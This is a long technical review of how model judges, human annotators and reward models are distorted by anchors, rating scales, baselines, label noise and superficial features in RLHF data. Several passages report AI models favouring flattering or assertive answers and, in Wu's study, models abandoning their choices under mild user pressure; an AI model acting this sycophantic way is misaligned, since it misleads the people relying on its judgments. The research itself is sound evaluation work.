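Language models now make many of the judgments that developers used to pay people for. Like a human annotator, a model judge has to give a score or make a choice, on some scale, with or without seeing other answers. In the dataset *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), for example, three model judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions about European financial regulation. A pair of answers became training data only if all three judges scored the same answer higher, at least one of them by 1.5 points or more. The judges unanimously favored one answer in 858 pairs, and 359 of those also met the 1.5-point condition. The number of pairs that pass such a rule depends on how widely the judges spread their scores, as well as on how much the answers differ.

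Model judges are also convenient for experiments because a researcher can show them the same answer thousands of times with different anchors. Each call can start with no memory of earlier ones, whereas the students who priced noises remembered their earlier prices. The results may not hold for people, but they still matter wherever models provide the labels.

### Adding features that shouldn't matter

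Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how irrelevant features in answers affect choices and scores. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, both by choosing the better answer and by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when choosing and 9% when scoring. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three features.

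This doesn't mean that 35% of the choices were wrong. MT-Bench has no correct verdicts to check the choices against, and some of the rewritten answers may have been better. A neutral rewrite would also have flipped some verdicts, and without one for comparison it is hard to say how many flips the added features caused.

A second dataset avoids the first problem. Each of its 400 prompts asks a question and sets three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only these rules. When both answers obeyed all three, the right verdict was a tie, regardless of their tone. Scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, but the judges picked the tie option in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

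So many ties could also mean that the judge is insensitive to differences between answers, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass this test perfectly. Rounding may also have contributed to the ties. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and such averages would rarely be identical without rounding.

They next tested whether the scores were robust or merely insensitive. They paired an answer that obeyed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer more assertive. An insensitive judge would have given these answers equal scores too. The two larger judges' scores identified the better answer about as reliably with the assertive wording as without it. Their choices between the two answers were also accurate without the assertive wording, but accuracy dropped sharply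 when the worse answer was assertive and broke only one or two rules. The scores were therefore more robust on this task, but the task suits scoring unusually well because the judge can check each answer against explicit rules without seeing another answer.

### Equal scores for unequal answers

Insensitivity is a more serious problem when there is no checklist. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and separately picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. It used only about 20 different scores, and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it picked between the answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs.

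Many of these ties hid differences that GPT-5 could detect. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the dataset's quality labels differed. When GPT-5 had to compare these answers directly, it agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66% for small differences to 94% for large ones.

Ties make best-of-n less effective. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. Landesberg measures the share of the possible gain over a random pick that a judge achieves, so this judge would get 0% and a perfect one 100%. With two answers per prompt, GPT-5 achieved 21% when it scored the answers and 61% when it chose between them, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures.

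The advantage of choices over scores is less certain when there are more answers to judge. Four answers need four scores but six pairwise comparisons, and choices did worse than scores in a four-answer test that accounted for the extra judgments. Some judges also score much better than others. In a test on 500 prompts with four answers each, scores from the newer GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible gain, while those from Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 24%.

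These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues if seeing two answers together magnifies any difference between them. A judge would then be more likely to notice a missing warning about ibuprofen, but also more likely to be swayed by a confident tone. Hsee's experiments with dishes suggest that people benefit from comparison for the same reason.

Close pairs cause the most trouble. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, neither statistically significant. Yet when the same models had to choose a winner, they did, and they often chose differently when they judged a pair again. A developer who records only one judgment per pair would train on these choices as if they were real preferences.

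### Agreement between judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied the two formats with a larger panel that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The question was how reliably judges can tell AI systems apart. Some disagreement between judges averages out over many prompts, but some doesn't, because one judge may consistently favor a system that another marks down. If the number of prompts is unlimited, the reliability of the average score is

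reliability = S/(S + D/j)

where S is the variance between systems, D is the variance from judges' lasting disagreements about them, and j is the number of judges. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula. These disagreements resemble the shared shift b in annotators' scores, which more annotators of the same kind cannot remove.

On MT-Bench's questions, a single judge from the panel's six current models could reach a reliability of at most 0.80 when scoring from 0 to 5. When judges chose between each system's answer and one from a fixed baseline model, the limit was 0.986. That estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is well above 0.80.

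However, judges can agree because they share a bias. In the same comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Both figures exceed the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates, which was 7.0 points. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels most of this bias but requires twice as many judgments. Scoring answers one at a time avoids it entirely.

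### Three scales and the intraclass correlation

A developer who decides to use scores must then choose their range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. Every scale allowed fractions, so only the range differed. The students waited about a week or more before switching scales.

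To measure agreement, Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance/(item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 3 and 5, and another scores them 2, 4 and 6. The item variance is 4, the rater variance is 0.5 and there is no error, so the ICC is 4/4.5, or 0.89. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because it is unaffected by the constant one-point gap between the raters. The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the first rater gave 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and the second gave 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the gap would still be one point, but the item variance would be only 0.25 and the ICC would fall to 0.33.

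The table shows the ICC between the people's average score and the models' average score for each item. The last column gives the average distance between the two on the 0-5 scale, as a percentage of the scale:

| Items | 0-5 | 0-10 | 0-100 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 11.1% |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
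| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| Answers from MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-5 scale, but the differences in the first row are small. The average distance between people and models was 11.1% of the scale on 0-5 and 12.2% on 0-10, a difference of about a twentieth of a point on a five-point range. By a rough calculation, an ICC of 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead of 0-5 over 0-100 could easily be due to chance.

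The dip on the 0-10 scale is larger, but it may come from a few annotators. Agreement among the six women was nearly the same on 0-5 and 0-10 (0.933 and 0.932), while agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 to 0.836. With so few people, one or two careless sessions could explain the drop. It would also be odd for the 0-10 scale to cause problems that the shorter and longer scales don't.

The best scale also varied by benchmark. The 0-10 scale did best on MT-Bench, whose items are the most similar to the answers that developers use for training. But each benchmark supplied only 25 items, which makes an ICC near 0.5 uncertain by about 0.15. The ICC can also be low even when people and models rate answers similarly. Their ratings were closer on MT-Bench than on any other benchmark, and the ICC was low mainly because the answers differed little in quality.

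The average rating from the 12-person human panel had a reliability (ICC) of 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales, which implies an ICC of only about 0.6 for a single annotator. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale, since agreement with people on the 0-5 scale ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores on one scale with its scores on the others. Consistency averaged 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, so some of this inconsistency would have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

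### Reference answers

Giving a judge reference answers may help more than changing its scale. Anand scored answers to MT-Bench's questions with a general 0-5 prompt and again with the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a 1-10 scale and includes reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Differences between systems accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores with the general prompt and 8.4% with the benchmark's prompt. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The prompts differed in wording, scale and references, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

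*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) provides better evidence about the effect of reference answers. Judges scored answers from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score got the judge's vote. Adding a reference answer raised agreement with human choices from 67.8% to 73.6% on average for 11 open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The stronger judges gained less, perhaps because they could already judge answers well without a reference.

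This kind of reference is an anchor too, but a useful one because it contains information about what the answer should say. It could also do harm. If the reference on ibuprofen only advised taking the pills with food, a judge might mark down an answer that correctly told the man to stop taking them.

### The choice of baseline model

Benchmarks often compare every model's answers with those of a single baseline model, because comparing all models with one another takes far more judgments. Many papers call this baseline the "anchor". Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They had each of five judges compare the answers of every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of 866,250 judgments. This let them calculate both the ranking based on all pairs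 and the ranking that each baseline would have produced.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, these were some of the results:

| Baseline model | Tau with the full ranking | Tau with the human ranking | Informative comparisons |
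|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

With 231 pairs of models, a tau of 0.957 means that 5 pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.818 means that 21 are. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst baseline with all five judges. A weak model can be just as bad a baseline. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the worst was the old Falcon 40B, with a tau of 0.600.

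Very strong or very weak models make poor baselines because almost every other model gets the same verdict against them. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so when o3 is the baseline, those prompts can't show which of the others is better. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models by comparing each with a baseline. If 10 beat the baseline on a prompt and 10 lose, the prompt separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs. If only 2 beat it, the prompt separates 2 × 18 = 36 pairs, and if none do, it separates no pairs.

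Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the baseline. The figures in the last column can exceed one half because the judges also distinguished slight wins from clear ones. From these percentages, one can calculate how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this lead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs

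n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))/0.05)² ≈ 617

informative prompts. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. With o3 as the baseline, only about 45% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need 617/0.45, or about 1,370 prompts. Even the most informative baseline would require 617/0.61, or about 1,010, and Arena-Hard has 750. A lead of 60% to 40% is much easier to detect, since it takes only 153 informative prompts.

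The evidence from human rankings is less consistent. In the table above, the gap between the best and worst baselines is about 0.26 (0.581 − 0.324), but the paper's text gives 0.19, which matches the extremes of 0.562 and 0.371 in a second table. Both gaps are larger than the 0.14 for the full ranking. But the judge's full ranking has a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, so a good baseline can't make up for a judge that disagrees with people.

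Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Their comparison is biased toward this conclusion because it sets the best and worst of 22 baselines against the best and worst of only five judges, and a larger set usually contains more extreme cases. Their advice to avoid the strongest and weakest models as baselines, and to test candidates on a few prompts first, is still sound. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

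The same problem could arise in training if the judge compared every answer with one fixed reference answer. Once the model improved enough for all its answers to win, they would all get the same reward, and the model would have nothing to learn from. The circular comparisons used for Nemotron 3 Nano reduce this risk because each answer is compared with its neighbors, which come from the same model and improve as it does.

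Changing the reference item can even reverse the order of two answers. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers at once, then replaced one of the three. The other two swapped places in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the list, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. Parducci's range-frequency theory does not predict such reversals. Some of them may be noise, however, since the models might also have ranked the same three answers differently a second time.

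### Arbitrary numbers in the prompt

Models also respond to anchors like those Jacowitz and Kahneman used. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 11 models 60 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has, after asking whether the answer was above or below some number. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for the small Llama 3.2 1B, compared with a usual range of about 0.4 to 0.6 for people. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, which inflates the averages because a shift away from the anchor counts the same as a shift toward it.

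Huang and colleagues also put an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before 40 other questions. By their criteria, this changed the answers to 5% of the questions for the least affected model and 68% for the most affected. The criteria count any sufficiently large change, so the results don't show that the answers moved toward the number. Across both kinds of question, the two models that reasoned before answering were the least affected, at 22% and 25% of questions. None of the remedies they tried eliminated anchoring, and giving a Llama model helpful background knowledge raised its anchoring rate from 35% to 51%.

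*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test than estimation questions about fjords, because the models judged text that was in the prompt. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, over 192,000 calls. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and had received a certain score on an earlier attempt. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

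The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.03. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Reviews of code changed least, perhaps because a judge can check code more directly than creative writing.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without a note and 4.36 with one, and the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 responded as if the note showed that an earlier judge had rejected the text. But on a text about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, which is much closer to ordinary anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined only a few texts this closely, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common. They also didn't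 test earlier scores above 4, which might have raised the judges' scores.

Two obvious remedies failed to stop the note from lowering GPT-4.1's score for the text about relativity. The drop was 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and 0.46 when it warned against using earlier scores. With the warning, however, GPT-4.1's score no longer depended on how high the earlier score was.

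A warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories for a company's compliance system. With no earlier label in the prompt, it classified 167 of 219 messages correctly (76.3%). When the prompt included a wrong label, it switched to that label for 17 of those 167 (10.2%), and overall accuracy fell to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label.

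The judges in this experiment are older than the newest ones in Anand's panel, but better models may not resist anchors. Reasoning models did best on the factual questions, yet the scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest judges in this experiment, fell the most. Developers can guard against anchoring more simply in models than in people, by leaving earlier scores out of the prompt and starting each judgment in a fresh context.

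## Training experiments: how much of the distortion reaches the model

An anchor on the annotation page affects users only if the shift it causes in annotators' answers carries over to the trained model. Training can dilute the shift by averaging over many annotators and prompts, or amplify it by searching for responses with high rewards.

### From a shared shift to a reward gap

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace a small shift in annotators' preferences through the whole RLHF pipeline. They are concerned that annotators who work under stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. The same algebra applies to anything that shifts many annotators' preferences in the same direction, including an anchor.

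Suppose annotators would normally pick answer A over answer B half the time. In 20% of the comparisons, something about the working conditions makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick A. A's overall share of the choices becomes

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

A tilt of three percentage points in the labels can become a much larger tilt in the model's outputs. A Bradley-Terry model fits a share of p with a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so when the share of labels preferring A over B rises from 50% to 53%, the gap rises from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β then multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.12/β). If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the fully trained model writes A 56% of the time when β is 0.5 and 77% when β is 0.1. Best-of-n sampling picks A whenever both answers are in the sample.

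Hiring more annotators would not remove the tilt, because the annotators share it. It may not add much precision either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they supply only as much information as about 48 independent annotators (1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1)).

This argument is theoretical and isn't based on preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20%, the 15 points and the 0.1 for illustration. They suspect stress because of reports about content moderators, but acknowledge there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. The formulas also assume a perfect fit to one pair and a policy trained to its ideal endpoint.

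A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, and its only input is the prompt and the answer, so it can learn a shift in the ratings only if the shift correlates with something in that text. If a form pre-fills a random score for each answer, long and short answers get high suggestions equally often, and the suggestions mostly add noise. But if the suggestions come from a model judge that favors long answers, annotators who drift toward those suggestions will rate long answers higher, and the reward model will learn to reward length.

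### Choices that annotators did not recognize

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences before testing what bad labels do to a reward model. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. A new page followed half of the comparisons, presenting one answer as the worker's choice and asking the worker to justify it. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the worker had rejected.

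Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unmentioned and may have gone unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't object to any. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

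Many people may have remembered more than this suggests. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the answer that Wu had swapped in, while 34.5% fitted the answer the person had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a questionnaire afterward.

The 91% figure is a rate of unnoticed swaps, not of wrong preference labels. An ordinary annotation site records the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it later. Failing to notice a swap also differs from anchoring, because no number or reference item influenced the original choice. At most, the experiment suggests that annotators hold many of these preferences loosely, which might make them easier to shift. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and this result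 bears more directly on training data.

Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when a user openly disagreed with the model's choice and asked it to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. A model judge that can correct a false record of its choice may therefore still abandon that choice under mild pressure.

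### Randomly flipped labels

To see how bad labels affect training, Wu flipped a random share of the 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. One had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred changed much less. These are the smaller model's results on 8,552 unaltered test pairs:

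| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. Suppose annotators pick A over B 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2. If 16% of the labels then flip at random, A's share falls to 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16, or 76%, and the gap shrinks to 1.1. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Random flips therefore mainly change the unit of the reward, as tired annotators do, and a developer could offset much of the change by lowering β.

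Wu argues that accuracy hides the damage, which is partly right. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the smaller model changed its verdict on 11% of pairs but lost less than one point of accuracy, because about 6% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Not all of these changes come from the wrong labels, since two models trained on identical labels also give different verdicts on some close pairs.

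Random errors also strengthened the influence of superficial features such as length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. When half of the labels were wrong, they contained no information about quality, but the model's ranking of answers still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. A distortion that only weakens the annotators' signal could therefore still lead the model to favor long answers.

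Which labels Wu flipped mattered a great deal. Flipping 30% of them changed 20% of the smaller model's verdicts when the pairs were chosen at random, 23% when they were the clearest pairs and 40% when they were the closest. Flipping the closest pairs also nearly eliminated the average reward gap in both models.

This is surprising, because if people are almost indifferent between two answers, reversing the label should lose little information. One explanation is that people weren't indifferent on these pairs. HH-RLHF doesn't record how strongly people preferred an answer, so Wu presumably measured closeness by the reward gap. As Xing's analysis of attention showed, a small gap can mean that the answers are equally good or that the difference is hard to detect. If the difference was hard to detect in many of these pairs, flipping their labels would erase the distinctions that are hardest to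 learn. Wu suggests that annotators also remember their choices least well on close pairs, but the evidence for this comes from the language models.

Finally, Wu used the smaller reward models to pick the best of n responses to each of 200 prompts, with n up to 64. The gain over picking at random shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and inevitably vanished at 50%, where the labels were pure noise. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on clean labels, so the test shows how far the selections departed from that model's preferences, not whether people would have liked them less. Every corrupted model's own score rose steadily with n, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer therefore can't use a rising reward as evidence that selection is working.

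Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones. But a developer who suspects an anchor in existing data has no clean model to compare against.

### Labels that err in one direction

Flipping labels at random is a poor way to simulate an anchor. If annotators pick A over B 55% of the time and 10% of the labels flip at random, A still wins 54% of the comparisons. If an anchor instead makes annotators pick B in 10% of the comparisons regardless of what they think, A's share falls to 49.5%, and B gets the higher reward.

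Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained models on labels with systematic errors. They used questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, including anchoring, and paired the correct answer to each with one that shows the bias. They simulated annotators who prefer the biased answer three times out of four. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the biased answer higher by log 3, or about 1.1, so best-of-n would select it every time, more often than the annotators do.

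Their remedy is to trust suspicious labels less. A model judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a bias, and the developer multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by

c = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which trust falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a c of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. When two rewards are nearly equal, a label's pull on them is proportional to c, so the suspicious choice counts about one fiftieth as much. Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way prefer the unbiased answer more often and perform as well as before on unrelated tasks.

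The method needs some correct answers, since Horter and colleagues tuned k and θ on questions with known solutions and used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge. It would also miss most of the anchors in this report. A judge can detect that an answer ignores base rates, but it can't detect from the text that an annotator rated an answer highly because the form suggested a 7. Because no people provided these labels, the experiment can't measure how strong or consistent real annotators' errors are.

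### Ratings and choices on the same answers

For HelpSteer2-Preference, real annotators rated two answers to each prompt and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare reward models trained on the ratings with those trained on the choices, using the same prompts and answers. The graded choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings. In 45.5% of pairs with tied ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

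Starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness ratings with squared error and others on the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also combined the formats by training on the ratings first and the choices afterward. The table shows scores on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score:

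| Data and loss | Trained on one format | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 93.0 | |
| Choices, strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices, strength subtracted from the gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss makes good use of the strength of each preference. The scores are consistent with this, since the best models of each kind differ by 0.3 points and each score, based on 2,985 test items, has a standard error of roughly half a point. The 0.7-point gain from combining the formats is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. They then moved the combined model's weights further in the direction that training on the choices had moved them, choosing the distance from more than two dozen settings. The resulting model scored 94.1 and led the RewardBench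 leaderboard on October 1, 2024.

The comparison is weaker evidence about formats collected separately. An annotator who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 will rarely prefer the second, so the choices partly repeat the ratings. Bansal and colleagues used separate groups of annotators for ratings and choices, and found much weaker agreement between the two and different best-of-64 results. RewardBench also doesn't measure the size of reward gaps, so a format could distort the gaps without affecting the benchmark score. The ratings model's reward scores typically stayed near the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, while those of the final combined model ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

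Wang and colleagues also found that annotators preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% of pairs versus 36.5%), perhaps because they remembered it better, or because stronger models had written more of the second answers. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't learn to favor the second. But Wang and colleagues also trained a model that reads both answers and writes a comparison, which could. Training it on each pair in both orders raised its score from 86.8 to 88.1, which suggests that the same distortion can harm a model that compares answers more than one that scores each answer separately.

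The strength of preferences made even less difference when Wang and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained directly on the choices with DPO. The three ways of handling strength in the loss produced models that scored 52.6, 52.8 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of about three points. A model trained with reinforcement learning against the final reward model scored 85.0, so in this case the training algorithm mattered far more than how the loss handled strength.

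### Features that reward models magnify

Reward models can also favor features that people are indifferent to or dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four open reward models scored the same pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated with winning at +0.36 when a reward model judged and −0.12 when people did. Verdicts from the reward models and three other models used as judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

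The results behind these averages varied widely by feature. Reward models disagreed with people on over half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Reward models favored the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

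Some magnification would occur even if the reward model fitted the labels perfectly. If annotators prefer the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the corresponding reward gap is 0.18, and the model scores that answer higher every time. A slight effect of an anchor or a scale could become a consistent preference in the same way, if it favored answers with a recognizable feature.

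Not all the labels in that training data came from people. The collection includes a dataset called OffsetBias, whose labels Wang and colleagues describe as judgments by GPT-4. Some of the preference for jargon may therefore have come from GPT-4 rather than human annotators.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, kept the label, and retrained the models on these pairs. The models' conflicts with human judgments fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The improvement was large for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But conflicts increased by about four points for flattery and five for lists, because the training made the models penalize features that they had not overvalued. A developer who doesn't know which way an anchor has pushed the labels could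 easily make the same mistake.

### The best and worst thing ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for sensitivities without choosing features in advance. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

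With "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed this individually. This resembles a framing effect in people, who pay more attention to an option's good features when choosing what to accept and to its bad features when choosing what to reject. The resemblance is only suggestive, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test it. One-word answers are also unlike anything the reward models saw in training.

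Annotators are normally asked which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. A comparison with 1.8 million votes from a website where people rank things and ideas is consistent with this suggestion. Agreement between the reward models' rankings and people's, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. To confirm the cause, researchers would need to ask some annotators which answer is worse and train reward models on their replies.

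Some sensitivities come from sources other than annotators, though. Most of the reward models scored common words higher than rare ones. When Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive each word was, this still held for eight models with "worst" but only two with "best". They suspect the preference comes from the language models that developers used to build the reward models. A distortion in a reward model is therefore weak evidence of a distortion on the annotation page.

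### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied an anchor or a rating scale for human annotators and then trained a model on each version of the data, though two come close. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the field has put enormous effort into reward modeling and training algorithms, but less into checking whether annotators' responses reflect real preferences.

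*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five form layouts for labeling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One layout put both questions on a single screen, and the others split them up in various orders. The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% with the single screen to 59.0%, and the share for hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%.

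Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each layout's labels. The table gives average agreement between layouts, where 1 is perfect, calculated from their results for each pair of layouts:

| What is compared | Single screen with split layouts | Split layouts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for offensive language | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Classifiers for offensive language | 0.71 | 0.88 |
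| Labels for hate speech | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Classifiers for hate speech | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Classifiers agreed with one another more than the labels did, as expected if training averages out individual errors. But for offensive language, the single-screen classifier still differed from the others, and the difference was clearer than in the labels. This is the best available evidence that training can preserve a shared shift while removing noise. The hate speech classifiers showed no such gap.

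The effect might be smaller in preference data. Annotators who saw a single screen were less willing to call anything offensive, and a change that affects all items equally cancels out when people compare two answers. The classifiers also did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts, unlike the reward models of Bansal and colleagues, which did best when the evaluation used the format they were trained on. Kern and colleagues expect language models to suggest more labels in future for people to review, and warn that reviewers may rely too heavily on the suggestions.

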